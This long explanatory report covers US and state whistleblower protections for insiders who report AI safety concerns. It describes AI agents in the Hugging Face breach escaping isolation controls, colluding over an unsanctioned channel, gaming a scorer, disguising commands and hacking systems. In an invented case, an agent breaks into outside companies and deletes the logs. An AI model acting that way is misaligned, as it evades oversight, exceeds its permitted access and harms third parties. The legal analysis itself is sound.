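# Taking Concerns About an AI System to High-Level Officials Without Permission: Procedures, Risks and Protections

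## What it means to take a concern to officials without permission

Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone who may be able to stop it. In the AI industry, insiders are current or former employees, contractors and outside evaluators with non-public knowledge of an AI system. Many of them work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies hold much evidence about their models that no outsider sees, so an insider may be the only person outside management who knows that a test went wrong.

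When managers will not act on a warning, an insider can take it, without the company's permission, to someone who has power over the company. This is an unauthorised disclosure, but it may still be lawful. It is a protected disclosure if the law forbids punishing the insider for it, which depends on who made it, what it concerned and who received it. Such punishment is called retaliation and includes dismissal, demotion, threats, loss of pay or equity, and similar harm. Many statutes also protect an insider who was mistaken, provided that a person with the same knowledge could have believed the same thing, a standard lawyers call reasonable belief. Statutes differ on nearly all of these points, so anyone considering a disclosure needs a lawyer's advice first.

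### Three meanings of "without authorisation"

An insider can lack permission because a manager has refused it, because the insider has bypassed the company's prescribed channel, or because the insider has broken a promise of confidentiality. These are separate prohibitions, and the law can override each one separately, as California's frontier AI transparency law, SB 53, shows.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars a frontier developer from using any rule, policy or contract to stop a "covered employee" from informing certain recipients, and from retaliating against an employee who does. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The recipients are the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate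 or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the act's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

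A risk analyst who is a covered employee runs tests that suggest a model gives expert-level help in making a biological weapon. Her manager tells her to drop the finding, but she writes to the manager's superior about it. The developer may not punish her for the letter, because the superior has authority over her. SB 53 also allows her to call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, even if the staff handbook requires every safety concern to go through an internal hotline. She may also have signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids her to share the company's confidential information. If she tells the Attorney General what the tests found, she breaks the terms of the NDA, but the developer may not enforce them against that disclosure.

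In each variant, the law protects a disclosure that the company forbids. The protection depends on who receives the disclosure and what she reasonably believed. SB 53 would not have protected her if she had posted the same finding online.

### Who counts as a high-level official

A high-level official here means someone whose office lets them make a company change what it is doing or answer questions. Company directors count because they can overrule the chief executive, although a report to them keeps the information inside the company. Regulators, law enforcement officers, legislators and government ministers also count, and they are outside the company.

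A disclosure is not protected simply because it goes to a high-ranking official. SB 53's list of recipients does not include state legislators or California's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office collects developers' incident reports and takes reports from any member of the public. The state's older general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, may protect some disclosures that SB 53 does not. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) summarises it, section 1102.5 covers disclosures to certain entities, and testimony before a public body conducting an investigation or hearing, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of law. An engineer who testifies about lawbreaking at a senator's hearing therefore has a stronger claim to protection than one who phones the same senator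 unasked.

SB 53 does not list journalists or outside safety groups as recipients of protected reports, however expert or well-meaning they are. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act leaves them out too. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) notes that the Act protects reports of danger only when they are made inside the company or to appropriate government officials. Part of the reason is that the law helps keep reports to the Attorney General confidential, whereas newspapers have no similar duties and exist to publish. The Attorney General's hotline must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review, reports from covered employees are exempt from California's public records law, and the Attorney General must weigh trade secrets before passing such a report to other parts of government.

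Whether an employee has permission to take a concern to an outside safety group depends on the company's consent. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with four outside assessors, including METR, a nonprofit that tests models and examines developers' safety practices. An OpenAI researcher who answers METR's questions within the terms of that agreement has the company's permission. Giving the same answer in a private message may breach the researcher's contract. The line between permitted and unpermitted disclosure is part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* gives both sides' accounts.

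According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, people who go to the press have usually raised the matter informally first, generally more than once, and then tried an official channel without success. When they turn to a reporter, they have often moved from recipients the law recognises to one it does not.

### What insiders complain about

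Some concerns are about a broken law. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and a large developer that fails to report one faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. An employee who knows that a developer missed this deadline can identify a specific violation.

Some concerns are about a danger that breaks no law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may clearly pose a risk without violating any law. Three months later, SB 53 closed part of this gap by requiring large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. The requirement doesn't cover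 smaller developers or any policy of a large developer that lies outside its published framework.

Other concerns involve false statements to the public or to investors. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. False statements to investors fall under securities law, which has the best-tested reporting route. Bullock and Arnold count more than $2.2 billion in awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012.

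A concern may also rest on a disputed scientific judgement. Two researchers can look at the same test results and honestly disagree about whether the model hid what it can do or the test was badly built. No document in the company's files will settle that disagreement.

Laws built on reports of lawbreaking handle the first and third of these groups tolerably well, because an official can compare what the company did or said with a rule or a fact. They handle lawful dangers badly, because section 1102.5 protects people who report violations. Bullock and Arnold give a hypothetical example in which evaluators find that a model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks once someone has bypassed its safeguards. The company adds weak protections, misstates its test results and releases the model. It then fires an employee who reported this to a government agency in confidence. Writing before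 SB 53 became law, Bullock and Arnold doubted that the employee would have any legal recourse.

SB 53 helps that employee less than one might expect. The hypothetical attacks would do tens of millions of dollars in damage, far below the act's $1 billion threshold. They would also cripple critical infrastructure, but that may or may not seriously injure more than 50 people, which is the other threshold. A person would also be directing the attacks, and the act's cyberattack category covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. The misstated test results might count as a violation, but only if they concern catastrophic risk or compliance with the company's published framework, so the same thresholds apply.

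Scientific disputes fit even less well. The reasonable-belief standard protects employees who make an honest mistake about a fact, but in these disputes the parties may agree on every fact and disagree about what follows. An employee can reasonably believe that a model is dangerous and still be unable to show a danger that is "specific" or "substantial". Some of the risks that most worry AI researchers also have no obvious legal category. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst interviewed by Transformer, thought that public health law might cover certain catastrophic risks but would less clearly cover the risks of AI persuasion.

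### The "Right to Warn" letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) argued that ordinary whistleblower protections fall short "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that concerned its signatories were not yet regulated. The open letter appeared on 4 June 2024, weeks after news broke that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign away the right to criticise it or lose vested equity. Of the thirteen signatories, eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two were from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. The six anonymous signatories were all from OpenAI, and four of them still worked there. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

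The signatories made four requests of AI companies:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise risk-related concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
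3. Support a culture of open criticism in which staff may also raise concerns with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In their last request, the signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

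California's SB 53 has since enacted parts of this. It voids some restrictive contracts and requires large frontier developers to run an internal process for anonymous reports, which must be shared with officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not create an independent expert body to receive concerns, and it does not protect people who publish them.

The letter's critics found it short on specifics. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, offered only one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. The Bing complaint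 still supports the signatories' legal point, because even if it was true, it is hard to name a law at the time that an under-tested release would have broken.

### The companies' objection

Transformer reports that executives fear broad whistleblower rights would make their companies unmanageable and let staff release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. At a frontier developer, this can include a model's internal design, which may be very valuable to a competitor. Bullock and Arnold favour stronger protection but agree that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to rivals. Companies protect such secrets even from outsiders they have invited in. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI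 researchers their jobs*, when Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access much like an employee's, it told its employees to share information with them but excluded model architectures, among other categories, because of the risk of leaks.

Industry pressure also shaped SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other trade groups opposed it unless amended. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of contractors from the whistleblower provisions among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

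The trade-secret argument is strong against publication, fairly strong against private disclosure to a safety group, and weak against a confidential report to an attorney general. Bommasani and colleagues judged that companies can give sensitive commercial information to government at little risk if the government keeps it secure. The argument that unauthorized reports make a company hard to manage is stronger than it first sounds, and it applies most to scientific disputes. Safety researchers disagree about evidence as part of their job, and a company could hardly function if everyone who lost such a dispute called in a regulator.

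But Hilton and colleagues had already conceded much of this, since they accepted that trade secrets should be protected and that employees must first try an adequate process. The remaining dispute is over what an employee may do when that process has failed or never existed.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI let two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, work on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning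 and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them later joined the attack. Many of these agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer, and the attack seemed to aim mainly at learning how that scorer worked. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had disguised some of their own commands. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the material, and they describe those tools as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators report no unacknowledged redaction that mattered to their conclusions. Their remit did not cover how OpenAI had handled the matter internally, but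 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from the company's own technical report, that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

### An invented case

Employees see warning signs of that kind long before any official does. The following case is invented.

A tester in California is an employee of a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million. Her job is to assess whether the company's models could cause critical safety incidents. In the logs of a routine internal coding exercise, she finds that an agent left its test environment, used a password it had found to enter the systems of two outside companies, and deleted the log entries that recorded this. A backup preserved the entries. Nobody was hurt, and neither company seems to have noticed.

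She writes a memo. Her manager and the head of safety read it, attribute the episode to a misconfigured network, and decide not to report it to anyone. The manager tells her not to pursue it further. Company policy requires all safety concerns to go to a reporting line run by the legal department, and her contract forbids her to disclose test results. A month later, the company states in a transparency report that the model stayed inside its test environment throughout. She still has access to the logs but hasn't copied any of them.

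If she goes to the Attorney General, she will lack authorisation in all three senses. Whether she can point to a broken law is less clear, because that depends on a scientific judgement about risk. Most of SB 53's definitions of a critical safety incident require injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and neither occurred. The remaining definition covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. She thinks the deleted entries fit that description. Her managers think the agent just wandered through a badly configured network, which isn't evidence of a greater risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If she is right, the company has violated the act by missing the 15-day deadline; if not, it never had a duty to report.

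The transparency report may give her a stronger basis for a disclosure than the intrusion does. Its sentence about the test environment is untrue and arguably concerns the management of catastrophic risk. The company will have trouble calling the statement reasonable and made in good faith, because two of its managers had already read her memo. SB 53 requires only that she have reasonable cause for her belief, so she does not have to win the argument about the agent before she speaks to the Attorney General.

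## Which people and concerns United States law protects today

A lawyer advising the tester in the invented case would ask whether a statute covers someone with her job and employer, whether it covers the concern she wants to report, and whether it covers the official she wants to tell. She needs a single statute that covers all three. She can't combine New York's broad definition of an employee with California's list of recipients.

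No general federal statute protects private-sector employees who report wrongdoing or danger. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, Congress has instead protected particular groups, such as railway workers who report breaches of rail safety law. It has passed no comparable law for AI, though a bill is pending. Protection therefore comes mainly from state law, and California's matters most because most companies that build frontier models have their headquarters there.

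### California's SB 53

SB 53 binds only frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two companies publicly known to qualify, OpenAI and xAI. That count is nearly a year old, and an employee may know that her company has crossed the threshold before any outsider does. The act also covers only people whose employment falls under California law.

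Whether she is protected also depends on her job. The protection applies to "covered employees", those responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear how many people that includes. One kind of incident, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, is unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained numerical parameters) that results in loss of property. Everyone in information security works to prevent that, so a broad reading would cover a large share of a company's staff, while a narrow one would cover only the safety team, or only the members of it who handle catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but that a court may have to decide. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition unprecedented.

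The word "responsible" suggests assigned duties, so a product engineer who discovers a danger by chance probably doesn't qualify. An employee whose status is unclear would want a document, such as a job description, that links her work to incident risk.

Danger from a catastrophic risk is the harder to establish of the two subjects that SB 53 lets an employee report. Besides setting thresholds for deaths and damage, the definition excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in substantially similar form. A developer whose model explains how to culture a pathogen may therefore argue that textbooks explain it too. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it does not cover an engineer's concern about a lawful military use of the model.

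The harm must also come from a single incident. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a model that threatens hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times might not qualify. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the act, notes that some models have already encouraged emotional attachment and contributed to psychotic episodes. A report of this harm would probably not qualify, nor would a report that a model gives terrorists expert help with conventional explosives, which fall outside the act's weapons category.

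A risk of $2 billion in property damage can be a catastrophic risk, but a report is protected only if it concerns a danger to public health or safety. Read literally, this excludes reports of a risk to property alone. A court might read the two passages together more generously, since otherwise the billion-dollar figure would add little protection for whistleblowers.

An employee needs only reasonable cause for her belief, but the Institute for Law & AI expects the test to deter people from reporting, because the harm from a new kind of risk is hard to calculate and a danger of 49 deaths falls below the threshold. The test will be harder for someone who finds a badly secured server, and has no casualty estimates, than for someone who runs biological weapons tests, which are usually based on a scenario that includes them.

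The other protected subject is a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, for which the employee doesn't always have to show a catastrophic danger. For example, a large frontier developer violates the act if it materially changes its published safety framework without publishing a justification, or leaves required information out of a transparency report. A developer also violates it by taking more than 24 hours to report a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Violations like these are easier to prove than a forecast of mass casualties, so an employee who has evidence of both should probably put the violation first.

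Finally, protection depends on who receives the report. SB 53 covers reports to a "federal authority" but does not define the term, and the Institute for Law & AI warns that it may not include members of Congress. Inside the company, the act does not cover raising a concern with a teammate who has no authority to investigate or correct the problem, though a report through the anonymous internal channel should reach someone who qualifies.

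### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees in every industry and job. Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) gives the full text, and Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* (2026) shows no amendment since 2023. An employee can report a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. The report can go to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation.

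In some ways the section goes further than SB 53. It forbids retaliation against employees whom the employer suspects of having reported something or of being about to. It protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law. It also protects family members, which matters because, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, both partners in a couple often work in the industry.

Because SB 53 is a state statute, any California employee can report a violation of it under section 1102.5. SB 53's whistleblower section, as published on FindLaw, expressly preserves this right for employees who are not "covered". Under section 1102.5, employees can also report a breach of the law to the Office of Emergency Services, which SB 53 leaves out as a recipient, because it is a government agency.

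The section does not protect someone who reports a lawful danger, and it does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. SB 53 has no equivalent trade-secret exception. A covered employee whose evidence includes technical detail therefore has good reason to rely on SB 53, while a colleague who is not covered has to be more careful about what she hands over.

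### New York

New York's general law, section 740 of the Labor Law, covers more people and more concerns than either California statute. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* defines "employee" to include former employees and people who work as independent contractors. They may report a breach of the law, or an activity that they reasonably believe poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger does not have to involve a minimum number of deaths or a listed type of disaster.

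The recipients covered by New York law include Congress, state legislatures, individual members of either, courts, regulators and police. A contractor in New York who writes to a senator about a dangerous but lawful model release can therefore have a claim. A contractor in San Francisco who sent the same letter would have no claim under SB 53.

In exchange, the section usually requires the employee to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor about the problem, and to give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct it, before she goes to a public body. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that a warning would lead to the destruction of evidence or to physical harm. The same is true if she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act, or that the activity could endanger a child's welfare. Someone who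 goes straight to an official should be able to say which exception applied, and a dated note written at the time would help her prove it.

The final text of New York's new AI law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains no whistleblower protections, although it leaves rights under other laws intact. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original bill included whistleblower provisions and that legislators removed them. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

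The RAISE Act will still help New York insiders indirectly by creating new duties for developers. It gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Once the act is in force, a contractor or former employee who reports a breach of these duties can rely on section 740.

### Illinois

Illinois, by contrast, included whistleblower provisions in its frontier AI law, SB 315. According to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*, the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main whistleblower section closely follows SB 53. It covers the same type of employee and uses the same catastrophic-risk test, but adds the state's emergency management agency as a recipient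 of reports.

In Illinois, theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. California's definition also counts loss of property, which supports the argument that its law covers information security staff generally. The same staff in Illinois will have a weaker claim to be "covered".

They may not need it, because the state's general Whistleblower Act already protects any employee who tells a government agency about a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The employee needs only a good-faith belief, which is easier to show than a reasonable one. The Act also covers reports to board members, supervisors and principal officers.

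SB 315 adds a sentence to that general Act forbidding retaliation against any employee who discloses, or threatens to disclose, "in good faith" a violation of the new AI law. The sentence doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure. The neighbouring paragraphs on breaches of law and public danger do, so a lawyer could argue that the new sentence protects even a disclosure to a journalist. An employer would reply that the legislature can't have meant to protect publication of a developer's secrets. Relying on the broader reading is unsafe until a court has accepted it.

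### Federal law

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of companies with publicly traded securities and of their subsidiaries. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended it to employees of private contractors that serve public companies. The Act protects reports of mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, and of breaches of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules or federal laws against shareholder fraud. The employee may report to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or someone in the company with authority to investigate. The Act could protect a researcher at Google DeepMind, whose parent company Alphabet is listed, if they reported that Alphabet had lied to shareholders about a model's safety. It would not cover a report that the model was dangerous if Alphabet had already disclosed the danger.

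The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers violations of the securities laws, including those by private companies, which can also defraud investors. It does not protect people who warn their managers from retaliation until they also report to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, told senior management that he suspected securities violations, and the company fired him. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that he was not a "whistleblower" under Dodd-Frank and could not sue under it, because he had not told the SEC. He had also missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint.

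Dodd-Frank protects an employee only if she reports the issue to the SEC before her company fires or otherwise punishes her. SEC rules now require that report to be in writing. Once she has reported, she is protected even if the company punishes her only for later raising the issue with her manager.

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers federal employees, which would include most government scientists who test AI models. It protects disclosures of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, a dispute about police staffing in national parks, a federal appeals court judged such a danger by how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. State courts don't have to follow that approach, but it gives a sense of what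 counts as a substantial and specific danger.

Unusually, the 1989 Act can protect a disclosure to the press, unless a statute specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about planned cuts to security on flights, because only an agency regulation had forbidden the disclosure. This protection is probably narrow for government AI testers, because a separate criminal statute forbids federal staff to release companies' trade secrets without legal authority, and much of what a developer gives them could be covered. The 1989 Act also excludes many political appointees and the main intelligence agencies.

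Section 4712 of title 41 of the United States Code protects employees of federal contractors and grant recipients who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or misconduct or lawbreaking connected with a federal contract or grant. It may be the federal law that insiders at frontier developers are most likely to overlook. It covers reports to members of Congress, inspectors general, the officials who oversee the contract, and people in the company responsible for investigating misconduct, among others. A nearly identical law, section 4701 of title 10, covers contractors of the Defense Department and NASA. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

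In section 4712, the words "related to a Federal contract" follow the reference to breaches of law and do not expressly limit the reference to public danger. An employee could argue that the section protects her if she reports any substantial danger her company creates, even if the government never bought the model in question. Her company would argue that a contracting statute can't apply that broadly. Her case would be much stronger if the government uses the model.

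Intelligence personnel have a separate route because much of what they know is classified. Section 3234 of title 50 forbids reprisals against employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors for lawful disclosures to recipients such as the agency's head, its inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. A 1998 law sets out how an employee can bring an "urgent concern" to those committees through an inspector general. An engineer who adapts a frontier model for an intelligence agency should use this route for anything she learns in that work, since section 4712 excludes disclosures about it. Giving classified information to an ordinary regulator or a state attorney general could be a crime.

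| Law | People | Concerns | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers responsible for critical safety incident risk | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breach of the act | Attorney General; federal authority; superior; covered colleague with authority to investigate |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees | Breach of a statute or rule | Government or law enforcement agency; superior; colleague with authority to investigate; public body holding an inquiry |
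| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Breach of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisor; public bodies, including legislators, usually after a warning to the employer |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No whistleblower provisions | None | None |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | As SB 53 | As SB 53, for Illinois's own act | As SB 53, plus the state emergency agency |
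| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Breach of law; substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Government or law enforcement agency; supervisor, officer or director; public proceedings |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Employees of public companies and their contractors | Specified frauds; breach of SEC rules | Federal agency; Congress; supervisor or internal investigator |
| Dodd-Frank | Individuals who have reported to the SEC | Breach of securities law | SEC first |
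| Whistleblower Protection Act | Most federal employees | Breach of law; gross mismanagement or waste; abuse of authority; substantial and specific danger | Almost anyone, unless a statute or executive order requires secrecy |
| 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Employees of federal contractors and grantees | Misconduct or lawbreaking tied to a contract or grant; substantial and specific danger | Congress; inspectors general; contract officials; law enforcement; internal investigators |
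| 50 U.S.C. 3234 | Intelligence employees and contractors' staff | Breach of law; mismanagement or waste; abuse of authority; substantial and specific danger | Agency heads; inspectors general; intelligence committees |

### The tester's case under each law

The tester has two things to report: the agent broke into two outside companies, and her own company later falsely stated that the model never left its test environment.

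Under SB 53, she has a stronger claim to protection for reporting the false statement than for reporting the agent's hacking. An agent that hacks other companies unsupervised fits the act's categories of catastrophic risk, but she would need some reason to think its conduct could cause harm on the scale the act requires.

The law protects her original memo less securely than it would protect a call to the Attorney General now. When she wrote the memo, the company hadn't made the false statement, and the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident may not have passed. Unless the intrusion itself broke a law, the memo is protected only if it qualifies as a report of danger. She might point to the federal computer crime statute, but it requires intentional access, and nobody at the company meant for the agent to break in. She would have had a harder case if her manager had demoted her for the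 memo alone than for a complaint about the transparency report. She could improve her position by writing again, this time about the false statement.

Section 1102.5 also covers the false statement and would let her report it to the Office of Emergency Services. She has little reason to rely on that section alone, because the company might claim that the logs contain trade secrets.

If she worked in New York, she could tell a regulator or a legislator, and her memo would satisfy the duty to warn her employer. Until the RAISE Act takes effect, though, she would rely mainly on the danger test, and whether she met it might depend on whose systems the agent had entered. Unlike a break-in at a shoe retailer, a break-in at a hospital endangers public health. Illinois's general Act would raise the same question but require only a good-faith belief.

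Federal law protects her only in certain circumstances. Sarbanes-Oxley protects her only if the company is public and she reasonably believes that the false statement defrauded shareholders. Dodd-Frank requires a securities violation and a written report to the SEC, so the memo does not qualify her for protection. Section 4712 applies only if there is a federal contract or grant, and she would also have to show either a substantial danger or a breach of law related to that contract. The laws for federal and intelligence staff don't apply to her.

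### Changing one fact at a time

**If she is a contractor,** SB 53 no longer protects her. Section 1102.5 doesn't either on its face, but she has two possible arguments. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is really an employee. If a staffing agency placed her, section 1102.5 can also treat the client company as her employer, although the definition it borrows excludes salaried professionals exempt from overtime pay. New York law would cover her if the developer had hired her directly as an individual.

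An employee of an outside testing firm works for that firm, not the developer. If the developer responds to her report by ending the firm's contract, even New York's law may not help, because the developer hasn't punished its own employee or contractor. This gap is serious because, as the Institute for Law & AI observes, the industry relies on contractors for much of its safety testing.

**If she works in product,** she probably loses SB 53's protection, including its ban on contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. Section 1102.5 still protects her if she reports the false statement to the Attorney General, but its ban on preventing reports refers only to an employer's rules, regulations and policies. A court might still refuse to enforce her NDA on public policy grounds, but she would have to report without knowing whether the court would do so. Her protection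 under the general laws of New York and Illinois stays the same.

**If the likely damage is $200 million** and few people would be hurt, there is no catastrophic risk under SB 53. Her claim that the company should have reported the incident also fails, because the deleted log entries count only if they show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Her claim about the false statement may still succeed, because keeping models inside their test environments is one way a developer manages catastrophic risk. A lie about that can violate the act even if this escape threatened less harm. New York and Illinois set no financial threshold, but financial damage alone isn't a danger to health or safety. She would need to show that the $200 million included, for example, a disabled water system.

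**The company has broken no law.** If the transparency report was accurate and the episode didn't count as a critical safety incident, section 1102.5, Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank don't protect her. In California, SB 53 protects her only if the danger meets its high thresholds, and section 4712 may protect her if her employer has a federal contract. In New York or Illinois, the danger need only be substantial and specific, so the same disclosure could be safer there than in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters.

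If no statute covers her, she may still be able to sue for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, a claim that judges developed. The Institute for Law & AI cautions that even a lawyer often can't predict whether such a claim will succeed. She also generally can't bring the claim unless the company has dismissed her, so it does little for an employee whose manager has only taken away her projects.

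## Raising the concern inside the company, up to the board

The tester in the invented case has already written an internal memo, and it changed nothing. She could still try the company's compliance team, an anonymous channel or a director before calling the Attorney General. Most insiders raise concerns internally first. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a 2025 campaign post, cites SEC data in which three-quarters of whistleblower award recipients had first tried to resolve the problem inside their organisation.

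### The written report to a manager

A manager can often settle a concern faster than anyone else. The agent in the tester's logs may really have wandered through a badly configured network, and an engineer who knows that network could show her that in an afternoon. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to employers, says that an employee may be right about a risk without knowing what else the company had to consider.

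A conversation may be enough to fix the problem, but a dated memo is much better evidence that the managers knew about the concern, which will help the tester if the company punishes her. The memo may also start SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident. The deadline runs from discovery, which the act doesn't define, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to define the term themselves. A company might decide that it discovers an incident only when its own review ends, but that position is harder to defend if an employee wrote in a dated memo that she thought one had occurred.

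In a useful memo, the employee separates what she saw from what she infers. She states where the logs are, asks the company to preserve them, and names the rule or published commitment at stake. She also requests a particular action by a particular date, because without both she will find it hard to say later that anyone refused.

The step has failed if the date passes without a reply, if nobody takes responsibility for the problem, or if her manager just tells her to drop it. A reply about the launch schedule is also a bad sign, because it doesn't address the risk.

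The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives, concerned that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing (republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). They did so months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say that no extra safeguards followed.

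Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told The Times that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, and he acknowledged "a need to move faster". He did not address the emails in his published remarks. The Times viewed the emails but did not publish them in full, so outsiders can't judge how specific the warnings were. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

OpenAI's own findings support the employees' concerns. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports from the company's technical account that the models lacked systems to review and block risky activity automatically. An internal team noticed by 26 May that the models had reached the open internet. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when OpenAI later replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged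 the breach more than 30 hours ahead. A company's replay of a known attack is weak evidence of how the monitors would handle a new one, but it suggests that what the employees had asked for would have helped.

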